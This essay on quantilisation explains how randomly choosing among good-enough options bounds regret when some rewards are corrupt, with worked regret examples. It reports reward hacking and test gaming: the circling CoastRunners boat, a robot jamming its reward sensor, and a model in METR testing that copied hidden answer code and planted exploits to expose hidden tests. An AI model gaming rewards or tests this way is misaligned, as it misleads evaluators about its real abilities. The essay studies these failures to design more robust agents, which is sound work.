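# Choosing at random among good-enough options when some rewards are wrong: quantilisation and its regret bounds

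## Partly wrong rewards and how regret measures the damage

Quantilisation is a way of choosing among options whose scores may be wrong. A quantilising agent picks at random from the options that score well enough, rather than taking the one with the highest score. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the method in a paper for a 2016 workshop, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced it as "an error-tolerant framework for software agents". Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) used the idea in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* to bound how much an agent can lose when some of its rewards are false.

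In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to maximise a number called the reward. Designers choose the reward to represent something they want, such as a clean house or a won race, and problems arise when the reward doesn't match what they want.

The best-known case is the boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The company trained an agent on CoastRunners, a racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players. Everitt and colleagues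 point out that it also lost every race. The learning process had worked correctly, and DeepMind (2020) traces the behaviour to the points, which made circling the optimal policy.

A second, invented example is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which from then on gives the highest possible reading. Everitt and colleagues group these two examples with an agent that deliberately hijacks its own reward channel and one that learns by watching a supervisor but misreads the supervisor's behaviour in one particular situation. They treat all four as a single problem in which the agent has to do well by the real objective using data that may be false.

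The same gap appears when people try to measure current language models. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, encountered it in June 2026 when testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. The test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. Discarding them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks and gave an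 estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR considers none of the three numbers robust and notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can influence how often a model cheats. Still, the first two numbers differ by a factor of more than twenty, and the only difference between them is whether passing the scorer was enough to count as a pass. These are test scores, not training rewards, so they show how far a signal can diverge from its purpose but not how the model came to exploit it. METR published a newer round of capability evaluations in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

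Models differ widely in how often they cheat. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, rates range from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The security company Gray Swan runs its own tracker, which gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The two use different tests, so their figures for Opus need not agree.

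### Two rewards in every state

A reinforcement learning agent moves through states. A state is everything about the present that affects what comes next, such as the room the robot stands in, or the position and heading of the boat. In each state the agent takes an action, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, which may use everything the agent has observed so far and may include random choices. In each state the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1. The states, actions, transition function and rewards make up a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

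Everitt and colleagues split the reward in two. Write R(s) for the true reward of state s, meaning what the designers want the agent to obtain there. The agent never sees R(s). It sees the observed reward

O(s) = C_s(R(s)),

where C_s is the corruption function for that state. In most states C_s leaves the number as it is, and the observed reward equals the true one. In the shower C_s returns 1 whatever the true value. A state is corrupt if O(s) differs from R(s), and a Markov decision process with a corruption function added is a corrupt reward Markov decision process. Letting the reward depend on the state alone costs almost no generality, because if the last action matters one can make it part of the state.

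R, C and the transition function stay fixed while the agent learns, but the agent does not know them. It knows at most the class of environments it might be in.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), makes a similar distinction for language models between a true objective that nobody observes and a proxy reward built from human ratings, AI ratings or automatic checks. It calls the difference the proxy gap. Its definition of a misspecified reward is narrower than corruption, because a proxy is misspecified only when it fails to keep the true order of preference among outputs. If every reward in the robot's house were halved, every state with a nonzero reward would be corrupt under the definition of Everitt and colleagues, but an agent that maximised the halved rewards would still do what it should. Counting corrupt states can therefore overstate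 the harm, which comes from false rewards that change which state looks best.

Most reinforcement learning methods already cope with noisy rewards, but corruption can make the observed reward a biased estimate of the true reward, and averaging doesn't remove bias. Suppose the kitchen has a true reward of 0.3 and the sensor reads 0.1 or 0.5 with equal odds. The average will typically be within about 0.02 of the true reward after 100 readings, and within about 0.002 after 10,000. If the shower has a true reward of 0 but the sensor there always reads 1, the average after 10,000 readings is exactly 1, and the extra data only makes the wrong estimate look more certain. The agent doesn't find contrary evidence elsewhere in the house either, since an ordinary reinforcement learner finds out a state's reward only by being in that state.

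### Regret, in a house with three states

To compare agents in such environments one needs a measure of loss in terms of true reward. Let G(μ, π) be the expected total of true reward that policy π collects in environment μ over t steps. The regret of π in μ is the shortfall against the best policy for that environment:

Regret(μ, π) = max over π′ of G(μ, π′) − G(μ, π).

Regret is how much less true reward an agent collects than an agent that knew the environment and its true rewards from the start. Worst-case regret is the largest regret over all environments in the class. Totals grow with time, so it is convenient to divide by t, which gives a regret per step between 0 and 1. The agent cannot calculate its own regret because it never sees the true rewards, so regret is a measure for whoever analyses the agent.

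A robot can go to any of three places and stay there. It observes a reward of 1 in the shower, 0.8 in the kitchen (where it bakes cakes) and 0.5 at its charging dock. If the reward is corrupt in at most one place, by any amount, the three simplest policies have the following long-run regret per step, ignoring travel time.

| Environment | True rewards (shower, kitchen, dock) | Stay in shower | Stay in kitchen | Stay at dock |
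|---|---|---|---|---|
| No state corrupt | 1, 0.8, 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Shower corrupt | 0, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Kitchen corrupt | 1, 0, 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Dock corrupt | 1, 0.8, 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Worst case | | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

Other environments also fit the observations (for example, the shower's true reward might be 0.4), but none gives a larger regret than the worst case in the table.

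Staying in the shower has the lowest worst-case regret, which may seem perverse, because a human reader knows that water ruins sensors and so suspects the shower. The robot has only its three readings and the fact that at most one is false. If the false one is the kitchen's, it loses everything by baking. Worst-case regret also doesn't depend on how likely each row is. A designer who was 90% sure that the shower was the faulty state, and put the other 10% on the kitchen, would expect a regret of 0.72 from staying in the shower and 0.1 from staying in the kitchen, and would choose the kitchen. The worst-case measure is for designers who don't have such probabilities or don't trust the ones they have.

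The two founding papers use the symbol q differently. Everitt and colleagues write q for the number of corrupt states, and they mark true rewards with a dot and observed rewards with a hat. Taylor's agent starts from a base distribution over options, such as what a human would do, and q is the fraction of that distribution, counted from the top, that the agent keeps. With q = 0.1, it draws from the top tenth, as in MIRI's example. From here on, q has only Taylor's meaning. N is the number of states, m is the number of corrupt states, and ε = m/N is the corrupt fraction. The threshold δ is the observed reward a state must reach to count as good enough. In the house example, N = 3, m = 1 and ε = 1/3.

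### The mirror argument

The table relied on the assumption that at most one state was corrupt. Everitt and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem showing that no agent can do well without some assumption of this kind. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, and rewards lie on an evenly spaced grid from 0 to 1, then any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

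The proof pairs each environment μ with a mirror image, μ⁻. In the mirror image the true rewards are upside down, so that R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s), and the corruption function turns them back again before it does anything else: C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). The observed reward in the mirror image is therefore

C⁻_s(1 − R(s)) = C_s(R(s)) = O(s),

the same as in the original. Transitions are the same too. An agent receives identical observations in both environments, so it behaves identically and visits the same states with the same probabilities. At each step its true rewards in the two environments add up to 1, and over t steps

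G(μ, π) + G(μ⁻, π) = t.

Whatever a policy gains in one environment it gives up in the other.

Let M be the largest total that any policy can reach in μ, and L the smallest. The policy that does worst in μ does best in μ⁻, where its total is t − L. The regret of π is therefore M − G(μ, π) in μ and (t − L) − (t − G(μ, π)) = G(μ, π) − L in μ⁻. These two regrets add up to M − L, so at least one of them is (M − L)/2 or more. The theorem follows by choosing the μ with the largest M − L, because that difference is the largest regret that any policy can have in any environment of the class.

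In one possible environment for the robot's house, every reading is accurate, so the true rewards are 1 for the shower, 0.8 for the kitchen and 0.5 for the dock. In a second environment, the readings are the same but each true reward is 1 minus the reading, which gives 0, 0.2 and 0.5. Staying in the shower gives a regret of 0 per step in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. The regrets are 0.2 and 0.3 for the kitchen, and 0.5 and 0 for the dock. Each pair adds up to 0.5, the difference between the highest and lowest true rewards in each environment, and no policy can change that sum.

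The factor of two understates the possible damage. Suppose all three readings are 0.5, and the true reward is 1 in whichever place a given policy visits least and 0 in the other two. The policy spends at most a third of its time in the good place, so its regret is at least 2/3 per step. A robot that ignores its readings and picks one of the three places at random never does worse than 2/3. With N states that the agent can reach and stay in, the same argument gives 1 − 1/N, which is close to the maximum of 1 in any large environment. Everitt and colleagues write in their conclusions that without assumptions no agent can outperform a random one. This claim is stronger than their theorem, but it is correct at least in this simple case.

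The paper also calls the theorem unsurprising, but it matters because it means that any agent that does better than chance in the worst case must get extra information from somewhere, and the designers have to state what it is. In the boat race, the points are consistent with designers who wanted the boat to burn in a lagoon and regarded finishing the race as a failure. We reject that hypothesis because of what we know about racing games and the people who train agents on them, and the points contain none of that knowledge. Similarly, a robot that leaves the shower to bake cakes is betting that the shower reading is false, but its readings fit equally well with the cake reading being false and the shower reading true.

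### At most m corrupt states

The rest of the argument assumes that at most m of the N states are corrupt, though the reward in each of those can be wrong by any amount. The designers need only an upper limit on the number of corrupt states, not knowledge of which ones they are. The assumption rules nothing out when m = N, so the theorem applies again, and it is unnecessary when m = 0 because all the rewards are correct.

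Everitt and colleagues give a slightly more general version. It includes a set of safe states, where the designers have made sure the reward is correct (such as when the robot is back in the laboratory), and assumes that at most m of the remaining states are corrupt. With no safe states, this reduces to the version above.

If no true reward is exactly one half, a limit below N/2 on the number of corrupt states rules out at least one environment in each mirror pair. A state can be honest in both environments only if its observed reward equals both R(s) and 1 − R(s), which requires R(s) to be one half. Every other state is corrupt in at least one of the two, so together the environments have at least N corrupt states and cannot both stay under the limit. In the house, the mirror image of the honest environment has two corrupt states, the shower and the kitchen, so the limit of one corrupt state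 already ruled it out.

Limiting the number of corrupt states is not enough to make the agent safe. The table assumed m = 1, but each of the three policies still had a worst-case regret of 0.8 or more. One corrupt state in three is a lot. The regret bound also needs an assumption about how many good states there are to choose from, because the limit on corrupt states does not determine that.

Why count wrong states at all, when it might seem more natural to assume that every reward is slightly off? Everitt and colleagues consider that alternative and reject it because all their examples violate it. Suppose that no observed reward differs from the true one by more than 0.05. An agent that simply goes to the state with the highest observed reward then loses at most 0.1 per step: the best state can look at most 0.05 worse than it is, and the chosen state at most 0.05 better. Plain maximisation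 would be nearly harmless, and nobody would need a remedy. The boat and the shower are not like that. In both, Everitt and colleagues put the true reward at zero or close to it while the observed reward is at or near the top of the scale. A solution copied from hidden source code is a similar case, with full marks from the scorer for work that the model has not done. (A limit on the average error is another matter, since a small average leaves room for a few enormous errors.)

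The count treats a reward as either exactly right or wrong by any amount, but real reward functions are rarely exactly right anywhere. Even on the main course of CoastRunners, the points only roughly track the goal of finishing first. Everitt and colleagues represent the boat race with true and observed rewards that are equal on most trajectories and differ only in the loop. This idealisation is reasonable for a failure in which a single loop caused nearly all the harm.

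If at most m states are corrupt, the cleanest solution would be to let the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. It might learn about the shower by asking a person in the kitchen, for example. Suppose that a corrupt state garbles only the reports that the agent receives there. If reports on the shower are available from more than 2m different states, at most m of them are wrong and the correct ones all agree, so a majority vote gives the true reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn every true reward this way, provided it can also get from any state to any other. Occasional careful human evaluation might supply such reports, and so might stories that describe what people value. But such agents are often much harder to build than ordinary reinforcement learners, which get only one reward reading per state, taken in that state, and must use it to decide where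 to go.

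## Why a fixed choice fails, and what the threshold and the random draw each add

An agent with one reward reading per state might still seem to have good prospects if corrupt states are rare and the environment is otherwise kind to it. Everitt and colleagues show that it may not. They call an environment easy if the agent can get from any state to any other, can stay in any state for as long as it likes, and finds high rewards common. "Common" has an exact meaning: for every level x between 0 and 1, at most a share x of the states have a true reward below x, so at least half the states are worth 1/2 or more. Even in easy environments, two natural agents can suffer a long-run regret of 1 − 1/N per step once two states may be corrupt. (If the designers have made some states safe, N counts only the others.)

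One of these agents maximises expected observed reward. Tabular Q-learning, a textbook method that keeps a running value estimate for each action in each state, converges to this behaviour in simple settings. The other agent is Bayesian and maximises expected true reward. It starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every environment in the class, and updates those probabilities as readings come in. If it concludes that the shower's reading is probably false, it avoids the shower, so one might expect it to do well.

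### Ten states and two false readings

The environment in the proof has N states and N actions, and action k leads to state k from any state. Suppose N = 10 and the agent has visited every state and observed the rewards 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, each once. At most two of these readings are false. The reward maximiser goes to the state with reading 1 and stays there. But the same readings fit an environment in which that state is truly worth 0.1, the state with reading 0.1 is truly worth 1, and the other eight readings are accurate. The agent then gets 0.1 per step while an agent that knows the true rewards gets 1, so the regret is 0.9. With a thousand states and still only two corrupt ones, the regret is 0.999.

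The second false reading keeps the environment easy. If only the top reading were false, two of the ten states would have a true reward of 0.1, but the condition on high rewards allows only one state in ten to have a reward below, say, 0.15.

The Bayesian agent fails in the same way. Once it has all ten readings it has nothing more to learn, so it settles in the state with the highest expected true reward under its beliefs, which need not be the state with the highest reading. Suppose its prior treats very high readings as likely to be wrong, and it settles in the state that reads 0.8. The class contains an environment with the same ten readings in which that state is worth 0.1 and the state that reads 0.1 is worth 1. The agent cannot tell this environment from the others with the same readings, so it settles in the same state and again has a regret of 0.9. If it instead settles in the state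 with the lowest reading, its regret is 0.9 even when every reading is correct.

For the Bayesian agent, the theorem requires a prior under which the agent strictly prefers a single state after seeing all the readings in at least one environment of the class. Everitt and colleagues note that such priors have measure 1 in any non-trivial class, so a prior picked at random would almost surely meet the condition. Some highly uniform priors don't, because they leave the agent indifferent between several states. An indifferent agent could choose among them at random, and the remedy is to make the agent do something similar on purpose.

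This theorem shows only that rare corruption and careful updating don't protect an agent whose prior is wrong. By construction, the Bayesian agent has the lowest possible expected regret under its prior. If that prior is sound, the agent was right to think the bad environment unlikely.

### Checking a state's reward from elsewhere

The Bayesian agent gets stuck because it can read a state's reward only in that state, and going back produces the same reading, as when a shower short-circuits the sensor every time. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) studies an easier case, in which corruption occurs at random moments. At each step the learner receives, with some fixed probability, an arbitrary reward of any size, and otherwise an ordinary noisy one. As long as the probability is small, most readings of every state are sound, and frequent visits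 let the learner discount the bad ones.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the value of an outside check with two states, A and B, whose rewards are 0 or 1. At most one of the states is corrupt. An ordinary learner reads 0 in A and 1 in B, and three possibilities remain: both readings are right, A is really worth 1, or B is really worth 0. The agent can rule out only the case in which A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, since both states would then be corrupt. (B happens to be at least as good as A in all three remaining cases, so an agent that goes to B loses nothing. With ten states the agent has no such luck.)

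Now suppose the agent also receives reports about other states, which the paper calls decoupled feedback. In both A and B, it receives reports that A's reward is 0 and B's is 1. If either reward were different, both states would have to be corrupt, so the agent knows both rewards for certain.

But the agent needed the two reports to agree. Had they differed, it would have known that one of the two states was corrupt but not which one. To be sure whether or not the reports agree, it needs either enough reporting states for the majority vote described earlier (three, if m = 1) or a single report received in a safe state such as the laboratory. If every state has one of these, and the agent can travel freely, the Bayesian agent's regret per step falls to zero over time.

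Stories can meet this condition because a robot can hear them in many places, and human evaluation can meet it because it can be done in the laboratory. Watching a supervisor act is a borderline case, since a person's actions mostly give information about states the person can easily reach. In one of the paper's examples, the agent's only evidence about which of two states a person prefers comes from the second state, where it always sees the person try to stay. The person may prefer that state, or the agent may misperceive actions there. An agent that assigns misperception the lower probability stays there permanently, and if it is wrong it suffers the maximum regret.

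Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into a working algorithm in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. At each step, their agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other. Suppose one available action presses a button that adds 10 to whatever rating arrives at that step. In standard reinforcement learning, the rating is for the action just taken, so pressing the button always earns the bonus and becomes more frequent. With two independent draws, the bonus goes to whichever action the agent asked about, and on average it cancels out of the learning update.

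In a simulated 3D environment, standard agents tampered with their feedback, while the decoupled agents did not and still performed the task well. The proof assumes that tampering shifts all ratings in a state by the same amount. A button that raised only the rating for pressing it would break this assumption, and the agent would learn to press it.

In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) use no outside reports. They assume that true rewards change gradually from one state to the next and that corrupt readings differ sharply from those nearby. The designers supply a distance between states, and the true rewards of two states may not differ by more than that distance. In their five-by-five grid, the true reward falls from 10 at the goal to 6 at the far edges, but two corners with a true reward of 6 give a reading of 11. The cells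 one step from those corners read 6 or 7, so the readings differ by 4 or 5, when the limit is 1.

The algorithm ranks states by how badly they break the limit and marks them as corrupt, starting with the worst, until the remaining states are consistent. It then gives each marked state the lowest reward that the limit allows. A standard learning method trained on the raw readings ended with an average true reward of 48. With the algorithm it reached 64, as much as an agent that saw the true rewards, though it needed nearly twice as many episodes to learn. The distance function must come from someone who already knows roughly how rewards vary. A whole region of corrupt states with mutually consistent readings would also be much harder to find than a single spike.

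### Accept first, then draw

Everitt and colleagues propose the simple quantilising agent for cases where an agent has neither outside reports nor a map of how rewards vary. The agent moves at random until it has visited every state. It then forms the acceptable set, which contains every state with an observed reward of at least δ. It draws one of these states uniformly at random, goes there and stays.

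With δ = 0.75, the robot in the three-state house accepts the shower and the kitchen and tosses a fair coin to choose between them. Its worst-case regret is 0.5, compared with 0.8 for the best of the three fixed choices. The worst case occurs when the kitchen's reading is false, because the robot then has an even chance of going to the kitchen and getting nothing when the shower would have given a reward of 1. Equal odds are simple and already reduce the worst-case regret a good deal, but they aren't optimal. Weighting the coin five to four towards the shower would lower it to 0.44.

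The random draw helps because the robot's designers assumed that at most m states are corrupt, but not which ones. For any fixed choice of state, the class of environments contains one in which exactly that state is corrupt. If the agent instead chooses uniformly at random among many more than m acceptable states, then in every environment in the class, most of those states are sound.

The regret of 0.5 is an average over the coin toss. The robot draws only once, so a bad draw leaves it permanently without reward, while a good draw loses it little or nothing. A robot that drew again every morning would have the same expected regret with much less variation, if travel loses it little reward. The loss per step doesn't shrink over time in either case. Mancuso and colleagues mistakenly describe the quantilising agent's regret as sublinear, which would mean that the loss per step falls to zero.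 The agent never learns from experience which of its acceptable states are corrupt, so its loss per step stays level, though that level is low when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

### The threshold alone and the draw alone

A larger example shows what the threshold and the random draw each contribute to the quantilising agent. Suppose an agent has visited 100 states and read the rewards 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. Any two of these readings may be wrong by any amount.

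| Rule for choosing where to stay | Worst-case regret per step |
|---|---|
| The state with the highest reading | 1 |
| The state with the lowest reading that is at least 0.9 | 1 |
| A random draw from all 100 states | 0.51 |
| A random draw from the 11 states that read at least 0.9 | 0.23 |

A threshold with a predictable choice is no safer in the worst case than plain maximisation. The agent passes over the top reading and goes to the state that reads 0.9, but if that state is the corrupt one, it still loses everything. If the agent instead draws at random from all 100 states, two false readings do little harm, because it has only a 2% chance of landing on either. But it then earns roughly the average reward of the whole environment, about half of what it could have had. With both the threshold and the random draw, the agent has a 9 in 11 chance of drawing a state with an accurate reading,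 and in the worst case those nine states average 0.94.

Using the threshold without the random draw is close to what "satisficing" usually means. Herbert Simon coined the word in 1956 for settling on an acceptable solution instead of searching exhaustively for the best one (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024, *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*). It belongs to his theory of bounded rationality, which explains behaviour by the limits on what agents can compute and find out. In the standard definition, a satisficing agent explores until it finds an action whose value exceeds its aspiration level, then keeps choosing that action to save the effort of further search (Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, 2018, *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*).

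In a bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards. Feng and colleagues give the example of a cloud service whose operator must answer 99% of requests in time and doesn't care which configuration would do best. They measure satisficing regret, the total amount by which the average rewards of the chosen options fall short of the threshold. If at least one option exceeds the threshold, their algorithm keeps the expected total below a fixed limit however long it runs. By contrast, ordinary regret, which is measured against the best option, must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of trials unless the agent knows something about the rewards in advance. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi show that a little knowledge may be enough, because ordinary regret also stays finite under their satisficing rule if the threshold is set midway between the average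 rewards of the best and second-best options.

These results assume that rewards are noisy but right on average, so they don't carry over to corrupt rewards. A satisficing robot with an aspiration level of 0.75 that came across the shower first would stop there. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi rank each action by the number of times the agent has tried it, multiplied by its average surplus over the aspiration level. After ten visits each, the shower would score 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 and the kitchen 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, and every further visit to the shower would widen the gap. A long record of good results is a reason for confidence when rewards are right on average, but a jammed sensor produces the same record.

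The quantilising agent, by contrast, saves no search. It visits every state, learns the complete ranking, and then deliberately ignores the order of everything above δ. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) also argues that satisficing is "not merely a cheaper approximation to optimization". Its evidence comes from foraging animals, which tend to choose variable food sources when they are short of food and reliable ones when they have enough. The aspiration level there represents a need, and the animal has no reason to doubt how much food it found, whereas Everitt and colleagues use a threshold because the agent's reward readings may be wrong.

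### Drawing over states rather than actions

Many reinforcement learning agents already act at random some of the time. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) defines an ε-greedy agent as one that takes a uniformly random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. (This ε is unrelated to the corrupt fraction.) A soft-max agent may take any action, with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's estimated value. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which neither kind of randomness provides the protection that quantilisation does.

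Put into numbers, their example has one good state, whose observed and true rewards are both 0.99, and one corrupt state, whose observed reward is 1 and true reward is 0. The agent has 100 actions, of which one leads to the good state and 99 lead to the corrupt one. An ε-greedy agent that acts at random 10% of the time reaches the good state only when it picks the right action at random, which happens in 0.1% of steps. More randomness barely helps, since an agent that always acts at random gets there in only 1% of steps. A soft-max agent can't do better than 1% either, because the action that leads to the good state never looks better than any of the other 99. In each case the regret is close to 0.99. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.99 or lower has two acceptable states, goes to each with probability 1/2, and has a regret of just under 0.5.

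The assumption of limited corruption explains the difference. It limits how many states are corrupt, but not how many actions lead to them. The more actions lead to a corrupt state, the more likely a random draw over actions is to reach it. Drawing among whole policies has the same weakness. If one corrupt state has a very high reward reading and there are many ways to reach and leave it, nearly all the high-scoring policies may collect their reward there and differ only in their route, so choosing among them at random does little to avoid that state.

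A satisficer that wanders at random and stops at the first acceptable state is affected too. Its choice is a kind of random draw, because it finds states in a random order, but in the example with 100 actions it would stop in the corrupt state 99 times out of 100.

### If nobody aims the corruption

Everitt and colleagues grant that randomising would achieve nothing if the environment picked the corrupt states at random. If two of the same 100 states are chosen by lot and their true rewards set to 0 without changing any reading, every state has a 2% chance of being corrupt, including the one that reads 1. An agent that goes to the top state can then expect a true reward of 0.98. An agent that draws at random from the 11 states reading at least 0.9, whose readings average 0.95, can expect 0.93. Randomising therefore lowers the expected true reward by 0.05.

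Their reply is an analogy with Quicksort, a common sorting method. Quicksort picks one item from a list, puts the smaller items on one side of it and the larger ones on the other, then repeats this on each side. A randomly ordered list of 1,000 items takes about 11,000 comparisons on average. But if the program always picks the first item, a list that is already sorted takes about 500,000, because each round splits off just one item. Shuffling the list first brings the expected number back to about 11,000 for every list. The shuffle gains nothing on lists that were already in random order, but it is still worth doing because the lists people want sorted are often partly sorted already.

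Similarly, in the boat race and the shower the corrupt states are exactly the ones the agent prefers, which would be very unlikely if corruption fell at random. I think the reply can be strengthened, because the agent's search is enough to produce this pattern even when corrupt states are located at random. Suppose the highest accurate reading among the 100 states is at most 0.98, and the sensor jams at 1 in two states chosen at random. A maximiser still ends up in one of those two states every time, because it looks for the highest reading, and the false readings are the highest.

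Recent experiments give some support. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models into text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, small grid puzzles in which the agent sees one reward and a hidden score measures what the designers want. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4 in a puzzle where the supervisor is sometimes absent, and 13.3 and 3.4 in one about watering tomatoes. The gap between the two scores grew when the researchers trained smaller models directly on the observed reward.

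Their version of the boat race is a less fitting example. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two cells instead of going round the course, but its observed reward was only 9.4, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and got 24.1. GPT-5-mini had settled into a poor habit, not the option with the highest observed reward, so its failure is little evidence of where a maximiser would end up.

With the two jammed sensors, all of the benefit comes from aiming lower. An agent that takes the lowest reading of at least 0.9 gets a true reward of 0.90, while the maximiser gets 0. A random draw from everything that reads at least 0.9 covers nine accurate states and the two jammed ones, for an expected reward of 0.77. The draw does worse than the predictable rule here because it can select the jammed states, which that rule avoids. Designers who were confident that false readings occur only at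 the very top of the scale could tell the agent to choose something high but not the highest. But that rule relies on an extra assumption, and it would fail if a single state falsely read 0.9.

In CoastRunners, both the threshold and the random draw matter. Circling scored only slightly more points than winning, so Everitt and colleagues suggest that a quantilising agent would have to give up only about 20% of the observed reward to choose from a large range of winning policies. The lower threshold admits these policies but does not exclude circling, so the agent still depends on the draw being more likely to pick a winning policy. In the case of the language model that copied hidden source code, genuine and copied solutions both get full marks, so lowering the threshold cannot help to separate them. An agent that draws at random from the solutions with full marks does well only if few of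 them are copies.

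## The regret bound, step by step

The quantilising agent does well when acceptable states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. Everitt and colleagues put a number on this. Their theorem gives a threshold that depends only on the corrupt fraction ε, and a limit on the long-run regret per step of an agent that uses it:

δ = 1 − √ε, regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √ε)².

If at most one state in a thousand is corrupt, the agent accepts every state whose observed reward is at least about 0.97, and loses at most about 0.06 per step. This bound holds whichever states are corrupt and however wrong their observed rewards are. Under the same conditions, the reward maximiser and the Bayesian agent can lose nearly 1 per step.

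The theorem assumes that at most m of the N states are corrupt and that the environment is easy, as defined earlier. This means that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that for every x, at most a share x of the states have a reward below x. Everitt and colleagues concede that an agent can rarely stay in one state outside bandits and toy problems, and they also give a more general theorem that doesn't require this.

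### From one random draw to a bound

Let K be the number of acceptable states, those with an observed reward of at least δ. An honest state in this set has a true reward of at least δ, because its reading is correct. In the worst case, m of the K states are corrupt and have a true reward of 0. A uniform draw then picks a corrupt state with probability m/K, so the agent's expected true reward is at least δ(1 − m/K). No agent can get more than 1 per step, which gives

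regret ≤ 1 − δ(1 − m/K).

The time the agent spends exploring and travelling doesn't appear in the formula. Because the agent can reach every state, a random walk visits them all in a finite expected time, and that time's share of the run shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a short run. If the readings are noisy, the agent can revisit each state until the confidence interval for its average reading is narrow enough. The same bound holds as long as longer runs use narrower intervals with higher confidence.

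The next step is to find how small K can be. At most a share δ of the states have a reward below δ, so at least (1 − δ)N states are acceptable, and the chance of drawing a corrupt one is at most m/((1 − δ)N) = ε/(1 − δ). Hence

regret ≤ 1 − δ(1 − ε/(1 − δ)).

It is easier to see what the threshold does if we write x = 1 − δ for its distance below the maximum reward. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives

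regret ≤ x + ε/x − ε.

The term x is what the agent may lose by accepting states worth less than 1, and ε/x is its chance of drawing a corrupt state. The small correction −ε avoids double counting, because an agent that draws a corrupt state already loses everything and can't lose a further x.

Lowering the threshold increases the first loss and reduces the second. With ε = 0.01, a threshold of 0.99 guarantees an acceptable set of only 1% of the states, and all of them might be corrupt, so the bound is 1. At 0.95 the bound falls to 0.24, and at 0.9 to 0.19. Below that it rises again, to 0.24 at a threshold of 0.8 and 0.51 at 0.5. The product of x and ε/x is always ε, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. The best choice is therefore x = √ε, which gives

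regret ≤ 2√ε − ε = 1 − (1 − √ε)².

| Corrupt fraction ε | Threshold δ | Smallest possible acceptable set, as a share of all states | Regret per step at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 1% | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.968 | 3.2% | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.19 |
| 0.04 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.75 |

Because of the square root, designers who want to halve the regret bound must cut the corrupt fraction ε to about a quarter. This follows from the premise about high rewards, which guarantees only a few states near the top of the scale, so an agent that needs more states to draw from has to accept ones with lower rewards. Suppose instead that a tenth of all states had an observed reward of exactly 1. The agent could then draw from a large set even with its threshold just below 1, and its regret would be at most about 10ε. At ε = 0.001 that bound is 0.01 rather than 0.06,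 and halving ε would halve it.

An agent that has visited every state can count K itself instead of relying on the guaranteed minimum. It can then try every threshold and keep the one with the largest δ(1 − m/K). If 40% of the states have readings of at least 0.9 and ε is 0.01, a threshold of 0.9 limits the regret to about 0.12. Everitt and colleagues list adapting the threshold to the environment as an open problem for their general agent. In the simple case, where readings are fixed and the designers know m, the agent can choose the threshold by counting.

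### Common high rewards: true or observed?

None of the calculations under this heading or the next come from Everitt and colleagues; they are the author's own.

The proof contains a gap. Everitt and colleagues' premise that high rewards are common refers to true rewards, as the formula in their IJCAI conference paper makes explicit, but K counts states by their observed rewards. A corrupt state with a true reward of 1 and an observed reward of 0 would count towards the premise but not towards K, so the acceptable set could be smaller than the proof allows.

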